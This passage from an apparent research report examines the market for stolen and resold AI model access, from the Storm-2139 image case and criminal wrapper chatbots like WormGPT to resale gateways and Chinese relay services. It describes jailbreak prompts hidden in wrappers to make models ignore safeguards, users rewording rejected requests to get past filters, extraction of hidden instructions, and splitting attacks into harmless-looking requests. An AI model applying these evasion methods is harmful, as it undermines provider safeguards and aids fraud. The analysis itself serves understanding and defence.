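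The effect of the lawsuit is hard to separate from the effect of replacing the keys. Microsoft says that replacing them had ended the use of those credentials by September 2024, three months before it sued. The company also strengthened its filters. The lawsuit may have stopped something that the new keys did not, because Microsoft alleges in the complaint that the defendants kept communicating to further the scheme until at least January 2025. It doesn't say whether they were still making images on Azure by then.

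Microsoft's action against Storm-1152, a seller of fake Microsoft accounts, raises a similar question. The company credits technical and legal measures with cutting fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. But Microsoft's more detailed account appears to place a 60% drop in sign-up traffic after technical work that began in spring 2023, before its first legal action that December.

There is no public evidence that the seized service came back, but similar services carried on. One of the proxies Sysdig found was still adding models in January 2025, the month the Storm-2139 papers became public. A customer who lost one supplier probably had others, although most of those proxies offered text models and might not have replaced an image service.

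### What the users wanted

In the role-play cases, customers got cheap access and forbidden content together, so it was hard to tell which attracted them. The image case gives clearer evidence that some people wanted the forbidden content. When the filters rejected a request, users changed it and tried again, and shared what worked. Michael McDonald, a Microsoft analyst who studied the prompts and images, thought it was "very clear" that they intended to produce prohibited pictures. Someone who only wanted a cheaper illustration would have had little reason to keep changing rejected requests, or to remove the data showing where the image came from.

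Using a stolen key made these repeated attempts less risky than they would have been on a full-price account. Azure was open only to customers who met Microsoft's criteria. When Microsoft confirms abuse on an account, it normally emails the customer, gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may then suspend them. If the key is stolen, the email goes to the victim, and the person making the images loses only one replaceable key.

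Price still mattered somewhat. In the complaint, Microsoft alleges that the defendants acted "at least in part" to avoid paying for licences and tokens. The three users who apparently made nothing prohibited may also have wanted to avoid paying, or they may have been curious or unable to get their own accounts.

Four of the seven users in the complaint were accused of making prohibited images, but that proportion can't be applied to all the service's customers. Microsoft discovered the service because of prohibited images, so it was likely to find the people who made them. If the tip about 3,500 users was correct and concerned the same service, the seven were 0.2% of the total, too few to show what the rest were making.

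The court papers don't establish why these users chose DALL·E when, in 2024, people could already download image models and run them at home without a company's filter. They may have preferred the quality of DALL·E's pictures, lacked a suitable computer, or enjoyed defeating the safeguards. The reason affects how much harm the stolen keys added. If most users could easily have made similar images elsewhere, cutting off the keys protected Microsoft's customers more than it protected the people in the pictures.

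## Criminal chatbots built on commercial models

Storm-2139 allegedly combined stolen keys with software to bypass a provider's image filters. Other sellers offer criminals a similar product for text, a chatbot with a menacing name that is advertised as refusing nothing. Most of the ones that researchers have examined are wrapper chatbots, which are apps with their own brand that pass prompts to another company's model.

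A buyer types a request into a website or a Telegram chat. The operator's server adds hidden instructions, often a jailbreak telling the model to play a character without rules, and forwards everything to the commercial model as a reverse proxy would. The operator may have opened the account behind the API key honestly, opened it with false details, or stolen it. Researchers usually can't tell which.

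### The Malla study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) was the first systematic measurement of this market. The researchers searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the selection by hand, which left 25 listings for 14 services from 11 sellers.

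The other 198 of the study's 212 bots were free ones that people had built on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites for hosting custom chatbots. The researchers picked candidates partly with a classifier for "not safe for work" text, and counted a bot as malicious if it gave a usable answer to a malicious prompt at least once in three tries, so many of the 198 may be general jailbroken characters rather than crime tools. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, nearly three times the average for a sample of popular ordinary bots, but some of that use could be adult role-play. All but two of the free bots ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The hosting sites supplied access to the models, so the bots' builders didn't need to steal a key.

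The researchers obtained nine of the 14 paid services, two as free samples and seven by purchase. Some came as source code that named the model. For others, the researchers watched the network traffic. They also trained a classifier to recognise which model had written an answer, using 15,114 answers from six candidate models. Six services used OpenAI models and one used an open-weight model. The remaining two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts.

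To test quality, the researchers sent each service 31 malicious prompts, three times each. Code passed if it compiled and VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, did not flag it. Emails passed if they were readable and got through a spam filter.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Model | Code that passed | Emails that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
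| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | jailbreak prompt | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% |
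| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and performance. The best example is the three services that ran on GPT-3.5. EscapeGPT was the cheapest of them but performed far better than the other two. Since all three used the same model, the wrapper affected performance, but buyers couldn't judge its quality by the price. BadGPT seems to have had no jailbreak at all, because the researchers list it as running on a "censored" model.

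Output that passed these checks did not necessarily work in an attack. The services wrote 50 programs meant to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software. Only 22 compiled, and none succeeded. Many just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. In a separate test, 83 people recruited online recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. The models were weak by today's standards, so the results are little guide to what a wrapper around a 2026 model could produce.

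### WormGPT's takings

WormGPT, the most famous of these products, went on sale on Hack Forums in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and cost €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year or about €5,000 for a private installation. Lin and colleagues list it at €109 a month.

They also traced payments to one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address used by WormGPT and put its revenue at $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That figure appears to be wrong. It is the sum of $26,783 for 0.241 bitcoin and $1,542 for 2.41 ether, which would make a bitcoin worth about $111,000 and an ether $639. In those weeks, bitcoin traded below $31,000 and ether above $1,500. The two dollar amounts look like the prices of one bitcoin and one ether that autumn, entered instead of the value of the payments.

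Multiplying those prices by the amounts received gives about $6,500 in bitcoin and $3,700 in ether, or $10,200 in all. This total fits the advertised monthly fee better than the published one does. The addresses received 84 payments, so the average payment would be $121, which is close to the fee, rather than the $337 implied by the published total.

Even $10,200 in payments may suggest more users than WormGPT had. Simonovich reports that it shut down on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs on Security named its creator, but payments continued into September. A website selling it was still up in June 2024.

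### New products on other companies' models

By then, WormGPT had become a brand that anyone could use. Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, got access to two later versions, both sold through Telegram chatbots. A seller called xzin0vich advertised one in October 2024, and its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. A seller called keanu advertised the other in February 2025.

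Simonovich used jailbreak techniques to get the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. The output from Keanu's version identified its underlying model as xAI's Grok, and its instructions were written to make Grok ignore its safeguards. A few days after the first leak, the instructions had changed, and the seller, whose product was mostly these instructions, had tried to stop the chatbot from revealing them.

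The instructions in xzin0vich's version told the model not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence, because models sometimes get this wrong, but this chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, which makes the identification more convincing. The difference matters for enforcement, because xAI can block the key used by a Grok wrapper, while a Mixtral wrapper may not need a key.

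The seller of Xanthorox, a more elaborate product, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing material. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that Xanthorox actually ran on several outside products, including Google's own Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

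Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes tests of the service with requests for malicious code, information and role-play. It says that ordinary commercial chatbots refuse any attempt to generate malicious code. If Xanthorox used commercial models to answer such requests, those refusals must depend a good deal on how someone asks.

None of these investigations established that a wrapper's keys were stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group comes closest. It says that criminals need keys to misuse models at scale and that a black market supplies them. Thieves get some of these keys by exploiting default passwords and other weaknesses in One API and New API, open-source programs for managing access to several models. But Google doesn't say whether Xanthorox's operator bought any stolen keys, and the accounts Google disabled may have been the operator's own.

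SecurityBrief's summary of Google's September 2026 report says that demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor has risen sharply and that average black-market prices have more than doubled this year. One criminal group collects AI credentials during break-ins and sells them to other groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The higher prices could reflect more buyers, fewer working keys or a shift towards more valuable accounts.

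### What the extra money paid for

In 2023, anyone could use GPT-3.5 for free through ChatGPT, and OpenAI's paid plan, which added the stronger GPT-4, cost $20 a month. BadGPT charged $120 a month for GPT-3.5. Developers could buy GPT-3.5 directly for about $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, so EscapeGPT's monthly fee would have bought 32 million tokens, enough for over a thousand exchanges a day.

This is the opposite of the role-play trade, where subscribers with a $30 pass probably paid less than a tenth of list price. If an EscapeGPT customer had 20 exchanges a day of 1,000 tokens each, a month's use would have cost $1.20 at list price, and the operator would have collected 54 times as much (*s* = 54 in the formula from the first section).

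A stolen key would therefore have saved the operator about a dollar per customer per month. Its main advantage would have been protection from a ban, as in the Storm-2139 case. The saving is larger with today's best models. The example exchange on Claude Fable 5.2 in the first section cost 3.6 cents, and at that rate the same customer would use $21.60 worth a month.

DarkGPT, which ran on OpenAI's Davinci-003, was an exception. It charged about 1.6 cents a message, enough to buy roughly 780 tokens at OpenAI's price of 2 cents per 1,000, so it had little or no mark-up on a typical message. It was also among the best at writing code. Lin and colleagues class Davinci-003 as uncensored, meaning it would produce harmful content without a jailbreak, so DarkGPT's operator had little to add to the model.

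Jailbreaks were cheap, so they don't easily explain the premium the other services charged. CodeGPT and MakerGPT cost 10 tokens of Hack Forums' own currency, presumably worth $5, the bottom of the price range Lin and colleagues reported. They also found that free public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a forum post by people who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot. They complained about their press coverage and said their product was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J. They wrote that anyone could get the same or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT.

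Hughes and colleagues found forum users complaining from late 2024 that working jailbreaks for the mainstream models were hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. Jailbreaks may therefore be worth more now, since a seller who replaced them promptly would be offering a real service. But discussion of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024, and users turned to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, which don't change once someone has downloaded them. If many people had wanted to pay for prompt replacements, interest in criminal chatbots should have grown as jailbreaks became scarcer.

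A wrapper gives criminals some of the anonymity they want, because they can pay in cryptocurrency and don't need an account with the model provider. But the wrapper's operator can read every request, and the provider may be able to as well. Xanthorox's customers were promised a private, self-hosted system, but the service used Gemini and other outside products.

Some buyers may also have paid for convenience, especially in countries where providers don't offer accounts. The Russian student in Sysdig's logs apparently used a bot for that reason. But the most likely explanation for buyers paying $90 or $120 a month in 2023 is that many of them believed the false claim that they were getting a special model trained for crime.

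Prices for image services also show what people pay to get around safeguards. Hughes and colleagues quote a seller who in 2023 offered to turn a photo of any woman into a nude for $1, or 10 for $8. They suggest that tracking such prices could show how well safeguards work, since few people would pay for something that a mainstream tool does on request. In early 2026, users could easily get Grok's image generator to produce sexualised images of real people. A fall in underground prices then would support their idea, but they don't report prices over time. Prices could also fall because open-weight image models had become easier to use.

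### Buyers who got nothing

Some sellers took payment and delivered nothing. Lin and colleagues made ten purchases and never received three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, although the websites promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared. The sample is small, but other users reported the same experience with WormGPT, and there were fraud complaints about FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD.

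A buyer who read only the listings would have missed these warnings, because the complaints were in other threads and none of the listing pages contained a scam report. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up.

Customers who did get access could lose it without warning. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired the two Davinci models as routine maintenance, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which had all received consistently good reviews, stopped working. Their operators could have switched to another model if the trade had been worth the effort. The websites of BadGPT and EscapeGPT also closed, so by March only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained still worked.

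### What forum users do with AI

While the Malla study measured what sellers offered, Hughes and colleagues used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums to study what buyers and other members said about using AI. They selected 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that mentioned AI-related terms, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

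The researchers found a lot of curiosity about criminal chatbots but very little sign that anyone benefited from them. Most posts asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the code didn't work without expert help. They saw no significant evidence that beginners had used these tools to learn hacking or build something that worked. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT in any month.

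Mainstream models were more useful, mainly to people who could already program, who often used them for their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners who wanted to commit crimes already had ready-made scripts. Where AI changed forum members' business, it was mostly in low-paid schemes that depend on volume, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, producing e-books and running romance scams. Even in those schemes, users described a lot of copying, editing and checking.

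Members of the same forums also actively traded accounts for ordinary chatbots. Many had hit their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account. These buyers had no need for a chatbot marketed to criminals, because the provider already sold what they wanted.

Other forum studies broadly agree. Sophos, a security company, studied several forums in November 2023 and again a year later, when it found many criminals still sceptical of AI, with a slight shift towards using it (Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*). *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three forums for the names of uncensored models and found only 32 that were relevant. Twenty promoted finished apps such as WormGPT. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to self-host an uncensored model, partly for people who wanted an alternative to the paid chatbots.

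Forums are an imperfect place to look for successful criminals, who have good reason to keep a profitable method secret. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that a method that worked would also bring status and sell products, so some trace of it should appear on forums. Their argument is persuasive for beginners and small sellers but weaker for professional fraud groups, which they say their data barely cover. The data also end in December 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

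### The reply from threat-intelligence teams

Security companies give a more alarming account of AI in crime. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in real operations. By May 2026, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use of generative models, and in the title of its November 2026 report it says that AI agents' role in attacks has crossed "a significant threshold".

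Hughes and colleagues distrust such reports because security firms profit from alarm and rarely publish their data. But these firms have evidence that forum researchers lack. Google can examine how suspected attackers use Gemini, and its Mandiant staff investigate break-ins at companies. Much of this evidence concerns government-backed groups, which have little reason to discuss their methods on Hack Forums.

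The two sides disagree much less about criminal chatbots. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that criminals struggle to develop their own models and that financially motivated ones had made no breakthroughs in AI tooling. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says the market has moved past the hype about malicious chatbots and that criminals use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages. That is compatible with the forum evidence, although Rapid7 thinks the gains matter more.

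Google's cases also suggest why capable attackers may not need a wrapper. A member of a Chinese government-backed group told Gemini they were a security researcher testing a tool. The malware HONESTCUE, which Google thinks was still at the proof-of-concept stage, prompts Gemini for short programs that look harmless out of context, then uses them to download and run more malware. Someone who can split an attack into harmless-looking requests has little use for a $90 jailbreak, but still needs an account or a key.

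## Large-scale resale gateways: Operation Bizarre Bazaar and Jet Night

Two investigations from 2026 describe gateways that resold plain access to many companies' models, without the criminal branding of services like WormGPT. In January, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, linked a storefront to attacks on unprotected model servers and named the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Pillar had watched attackers look for servers they could use. In November, Google published its report on Mandiant's LLMjacking cases, one of which involved a gateway called Jet Night. Mandiant's investigators started from companies that had been billed for the stolen usage.

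### Pillar's decoys

Pillar built a honeypot that imitated common mistakes in running AI systems. Attackers went after Ollama servers with no password, test systems that developers had left open to the internet, customer-service chatbots with no limit on use, and MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. Over 40 days, the honeypot recorded the 35,000 attack sessions cited in the first section. (Pillar's average of 972 a day implies 36 days of recording, but little depends on the difference.)

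It is less clear whose sessions these were. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* associates all 35,000 with the operation, but Pillar Security attributes them to several actors in a longer version of its report. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, and Pillar had not confirmed any connection between that campaign and the storefront. If the share had been 60% throughout, 14,000 sessions would have come from everyone else, including the storefront.

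A session can also involve very little activity. Vectoral, a company that builds fraud-detection models, ran 14 similar decoys for four weeks from late October 2026. The decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 IP addresses (Lenhard, 2026, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*). Roughly three-quarters of the requests only checked what the server was running, for example by asking for a list of models or the software version. Only about 680 of the addresses (6%) ever asked a model to generate anything. Elzer and colleagues saw a similar pattern at their decoys. Pillar's 35,000 sessions are therefore good evidence that people constantly search for open servers, but weak evidence of how much computing anyone stole.

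### From scan to storefront

Pillar Security describes a three-stage chain. In the first stage, bots search the internet for AI servers that accept requests from anyone. Attackers can skip much of this work by using Shodan and Censys, public search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices.

The second stage is validation. A machine that Pillar ties to the storefront tried dummy keys like those developers use in testing, asked which models a server offered, and assessed the quality of its answers. These checks help distinguish servers that can handle paying customers' work from those that are broken, slow, or running a tiny model.

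In the third stage, a storefront called "The Unified LLM API Gateway" sold access to models from more than 30 providers at a reported discount of 40-60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and ran on a Dutch "bulletproof" host, one that tolerates customers who attract abuse complaints. Buyers could pay in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

If customers paid according to use, the discount means the seller collected 40 to 60 cents per dollar of list-price value (*s* between 0.4 and 0.6). The operator of the $30 role-play pass probably collected less than 10 cents. Charging by use also protects a gateway from losing money on heavy users, who make an unlimited plan unprofitable.

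The price and payment methods would have made the shop look fairly normal. A buyer might assume a 40% discount came from a bulk deal. Accepting PayPal is risky for an operator, because PayPal has more information about its account holders than a cryptocurrency network does and can freeze their money. But it probably attracts customers who don't use cryptocurrency and may not think of themselves as buying stolen goods.

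### How firmly the evidence links the stages

The evidence linking the scanners to the storefront is timing. On average, the storefront's validation attempts came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Pillar suggests that the operator may watch the results that Shodan and Censys publish, or may run its own scanners. In the first case, the scanning is done by search engines that serve security researchers and anyone else who signs up, not by a criminal partner.

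Pillar's two accounts also differ on how many people were involved. Its main report describes "three interconnected threat actors", while the longer version attributes the whole chain to one operator, who goes by "Hecker".

Stronger evidence connects the validation machine to the shop. Pillar places both in the same block of 256 internet addresses at the Dutch host. But a host can rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers, and one that tolerates abuse probably has several customers who attack other people's servers.

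The alias comes from the storefront's administration page, which displayed the greeting "Hiii I'm Hecker". Pillar also found technical overlaps with another AI service, NexeonAI, which others had publicly accused of attacking its competitors' websites. One overlap, shared name servers at the internet company Cloudflare, is weak evidence because Cloudflare assigns the same ones to many customers. Neither Pillar nor SecurityWeek quotes any response from Hecker or the storefront.

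The source of the resold access is the least certain part of the case. An open Ollama server normally runs open-weight models, so it can't supply Claude or GPT. To sell those, a gateway needs keys, accounts or somebody's unprotected chatbot that passes requests to a paid model. Pillar says the storefront resold access "without legitimate authorization", but it describes only testing at the decoys, with no sign of customers' prompts, and it doesn't report a victim's bill. Researchers could have checked for a link between the storefront and the decoys by buying access, sending a distinctive prompt and seeing whether it reached a decoy.

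Pillar therefore makes a good case that someone connected to the storefront was testing other people's servers. It is still unclear whether those servers supplied much of what the storefront sold.

### Jet Night and Google's large numbers

The Jet Night case includes a victim who was billed, which Pillar's case does not. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) reports that Jet Night advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. Google counts Jet Night among the LLM Mixers.

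News reports set several large figures from Google side by side, and a reader could easily take them all for one disaster. They come from at least two separate cases:

| Google's finding | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| More than 500,000 calls in under eight hours | The Jet Night case |
| Almost $1 million in token costs | The Jet Night case, charged to one company |
| More than $100,000 in charges, run up "quickly" | A separate case involving a group that Google calls UNC6993 |
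| More than $100,000 in a single day | A peak seen "across individual incidents" |
| Up to $1 million in total before the access ended | "Some organizations", probably including Jet Night's victim |
| Model services switched on where the victim had never used them | Several incidents |

Sugue attributes the 500,000 calls to "one case" and the near-million to "one incident", so it is unclear whether they are the same event. Duggan attributes both to Jet Night, as does Antipov (2026) in the Russian news report *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours").

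Duggan points out that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so nobody can calculate an average from these figures. They come from the large cases that Google chose to publish. Duggan also notes that The Register's headline, "$100K+ per day", is a paraphrase. It makes the worst day sound like a normal daily rate.

Even within the Jet Night case, the million-dollar bill and the 500,000 calls probably cover different periods. If the whole bill had come from those calls, each would have cost about $2. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, $2 pays for 250,000 tokens of fresh input, the length of a few novels. Coding agents sometimes send that much, but it would be a very high average. The bill would also have grown by about $125,000 an hour. Google probably wouldn't have described its worst day as "exceeding $100,000" if one victim had lost nearly ten times that in eight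 hours. The calls were more likely one eight-hour burst in a theft that lasted for days or weeks.

UNC6993 instead got into a company's cloud through a misconfigured service account key, a credential meant for software rather than a person. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that the group then gave itself permission to use an AI service, and Antipov adds that it tried to create more keys. UNC6993 also ran a web page that posed as a portal for joining a group of AI users. Visitors who pasted in a token from the real AI service gave the thieves a logged-in session, so the thieves didn't need a password or a second login step.

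### Accounts that had never used AI

David says that attackers switched on services such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Gemini API for themselves, and that charges mounted within "minutes or hours". Duggan mentions a related method from October 2026, in which attackers linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts, so the victims paid for models that ran outside their own projects.

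The first AI charge should look suspicious to a company that has never used AI, but the company may have nobody assigned to watch for one.

Sugue describes a "burn and rotate" method, in which one attacker created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while tracking the cost to the victim on the cloud provider's billing page. Duggan says the attacker rotated accounts to get around rate limits, which restrict how much one account can use in a given time. A reseller could also use the billing page to measure how much access it had delivered.

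### How many $60 subscriptions make $1 million

At $60 each, it takes 16,667 monthly subscriptions to bring in $1 million. That could mean 16,667 people subscribing for one month or about 1,400 people subscribing for a year.

No source gives Jet Night's number of customers, but Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* offers a rough comparison. It reports that a configuration error exposed the user count of Poison Claude, another cut-price service, which ran on promotional cloud credits and had nearly 900 active users. If Jet Night also had 900 subscribers, and the victim's nearly $1 million in usage built up over one month, each subscriber would have used about $1,100 worth of access. That is close to the first section's example of a gateway that collects 5% of list price.

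Few people could use that much by chatting. At 3.6 cents for the short exchange in the first section, it would take about 1,000 exchanges every day. A coding agent uses it up much faster. At 80 cents a step, as in the first section's example without caching, $1,100 lasts about 1,400 steps.

The burst of calls also suggests that programs made many of them. Users of the $30 pass sent roughly one message every 54 seconds while active. At that pace, Jet Night would have needed some 940 people chatting at once to produce over 17 calls a second. Fewer than 90 programs running at once, each making a call every five seconds, could have produced the same traffic. The number of calls doesn't show whether the programs were writing ordinary software or attacking someone.

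These estimates could be far off in either direction. The charges may have built up over several months, which would give Jet Night more revenue to set against them. Jet Night may also have drawn on other victims whose bills Mandiant did not see, which would put the true cost of serving its customers above $1 million.

### How sure Google is about the stolen keys

David writes that Google "believes" Jet Night runs on stolen keys. Duggan puts it a little more strongly, reporting Google's view that the service relies on them to make a profit. Both describe an assessment of the whole business, without citing an admission by the operator or records of where all the keys came from.

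The best evidence of theft is the almost $1 million in token costs that Google says Jet Night passed to a company that had not agreed to pay them. At least part of Jet Night's supply must therefore have been stolen. Duggan says that Jet Night made the 500,000 calls, while David attributes them to "one threat actor". Jet Night's operators may have stolen the access themselves or got it from a thief.

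The low price is weaker evidence. Poison Claude shows that a seller can undercut the official price with free credits, and an honest seller could offer an unlimited plan at $60 if most subscribers made little use of it. Jet Night also posted outage notices on Telegram. Outages would be expected if a provider were blocking stolen keys, but legitimate services have them too.

It is therefore very likely that Jet Night used stolen access, and less certain that it used nothing else.

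### Why thieves and sellers specialise

According to Muncaster, Google noticed a "division of labor" between criminals who break in and those who then make money from the access. Both groups have an economic incentive to specialize.

A stolen key may stop working at any time, so a thief who takes time to find customers loses income. In the first section's example, a key without a spend cap earned its reseller $500 over ten days. A thief who spends eight of those days finding customers earns $100 in the remaining two. A gateway with enough customers waiting could use the key from the first day and earn $500. If the gateway buys the key for $250, the thief makes $150 more than by reselling the access independently, and the gateway has $250 left to cover its costs.

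A gateway that pays a thief in advance for a key also takes on the risk that the key will stop working, but it can spread that risk over many keys. If each key has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a given day, a seller with only one will be out of business after ten days on average. A gateway with 30 keys will lose about three a day, but can keep serving its customers as long as it replaces them. Pooling keys works less well if a provider recognises the gateway's traffic and blocks many of them together, which is one possible cause of Jet Night's outages.

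Running the gateway takes little original software. Google found one actor using free open-source programs to pool credentials and measure customers' use. A seller still needs a steady supply of keys and a reputation that brings customers back.

Sellers are also more exposed than thieves, because a storefront has to advertise, take payments and answer complaints, while a thief can deal with a few trusted buyers. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft could name alleged suppliers but couldn't say where all of their keys came from.

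Thieves who break into a company's systems may take more than AI access. Antipov reports that the attackers in Google's cases also searched internal code and databases for passwords, and set up hidden accounts so they could return. Some turned a limited key into an administrator's key by exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, software that companies use to route requests to different models. Such an intruder can sell the AI access to a gateway and either keep the rest or sell it to someone else.

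The evidence for separate stages is stronger than the evidence for separate people. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) planted fake AWS credentials on decoy servers and watched one operator steal 53 of them over six days. The operator tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of stealing it. In the last run, one machine took a credential and a second machine, which had never visited the decoys, tested it, but hrbrmstr attributes all the activity to a single operator running one script. The experiment did not show what the operator would have done with a working credential.

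Pillar's chain could likewise be the work of one person with several machines. The clearest sign of trade between separate groups comes from Google's September report, which describes a gang that sells AI credentials to other criminals. Even in that case, the public accounts give no price for an individual sale, so outsiders can't tell how thieves and gateways divide the money.

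## Relay services, free allowances and substituted models

At least part of what Jet Night sold was stolen. Many other unofficial resellers offer the same models at similar or lower prices, but they get much of their supply by splitting subscriptions between customers, collecting promotional credits and opening accounts under false names, rather than from hijacked accounts. The best-documented market for these relay services is China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access.

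### How a transfer station works

Chinese developers call a relay a "transfer station". Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes one as a server outside China that forwards requests to Anthropic and returns the answers. Customers point their software at the relay's address instead of Anthropic's and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they need neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) says cryptocurrency also makes the trade easier.

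Several trades supply the relay. Merchants open or buy accounts in bulk, other sellers provide foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks, and programmers study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. Qian writes that almost nobody runs the whole chain. When Anthropic closes a batch of accounts, the relay can buy more from the same merchants, and its customers may notice only a short interruption. Hou and colleagues, citing the security firm Team Cymru's September 2026 study of such relays, note that a relay can manage its own customer accounts, limits and charges.

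Qian's list of customers includes professors, students, hobbyists, developers who want the coding tool Claude Code, companies, and small resellers who buy wholesale and sell on through the shopping site Taobao. She relies partly on informal conversations, so she can't say what share each group makes up. These customers can't buy from Anthropic directly, which is enough to explain why they use a relay without assuming a criminal purpose.

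The number of relays depends on what one counts. The headline of Markovic (2026) is *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but the article's summary gives a figure of over 10,800 servers that help users in China hide their identity. The lower figure is the safer estimate for China. Both figures count servers rather than businesses, and one operator can run many servers, while some developers set up a relay only for themselves.

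Relays typically charge about 1 yuan, or roughly 14 cents, for use that Anthropic prices at $1, according to Qian. That is a discount of about 86%. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese user reports that dozens of services on Taobao charge a fifth to a tenth of official prices.

Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found even lower prices. He tracks 49 relays for the fraud-detection company Vectoral, and the ten cheapest have median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which is about 0.13 yuan, or a little under 2 cents, per dollar of credit. Lenhard's article misreports the 0.13 as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent.

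Neither the Chinese nor the American government likes the trade. Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but most relays do neither. Qian says small relays usually escape punishment, but the risk grows with the business. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reported that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June 2026 that relays could expose their data and feed an illegal trade in it. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the US government already has the legal tools to pursue the resellers.

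### Stolen, shared and free supply

A relay can draw on several sources at once, and they differ in who ends up paying:

| Source of access | What the relay operator pays | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key or hijacked account | The price of the credential, if any | The account holder |
| Account opened with a stolen card | The price of the card details and account | The cardholder, the bank or the provider, depending on who refunds the charge |
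| Subscription split between customers | The flat fee | The provider, if the combined use costs more to serve than the fee |
| Promotional credits and free tiers | The cost of creating or buying accounts | The provider or cloud platform |
| Paid account under a false identity | The normal price, or an educational or corporate discount | Possibly nobody, though the provider serves someone it meant to exclude |

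Only the first source is LLMjacking as the field defines it. The second is also theft, but the victim is the cardholder. The others usually break a provider's terms and may involve fraud, but no customer gets a bill for someone else's use.

The size of each source is hard to estimate. Qian calls stolen cards a "darker" input and says their share is hard to verify. Willison (2026), summarising Lenhard's findings, lists free trials and unprotected customer-support chatbots first, and says that resellers "sometimes" use stolen cards or reverse their payments afterwards. That order suggests stolen cards are a minor source, but nobody has published a breakdown.

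Shared subscriptions can explain a large discount without any theft. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows $2,000 worth of use at API prices. An operator who sells all of it to several customers at 85% off collects $300 and makes $100 before other costs. The provider still receives its full subscription fee. The relay depends on the provider pricing its plans for people who use much less than the maximum.

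Accounts created for resale may also last longer than stolen ones, because they have no legitimate owner who might notice the use. A seller whom Okta's researchers contacted gave this reason for charging $40 for a "created" account with an AI video service. He was banned from a criminal forum for cheating customers, so his claim is weak evidence. But the reasoning is sound, so relay operators might prefer fake accounts even when stolen keys are available.

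### Poison Claude's promotional credits

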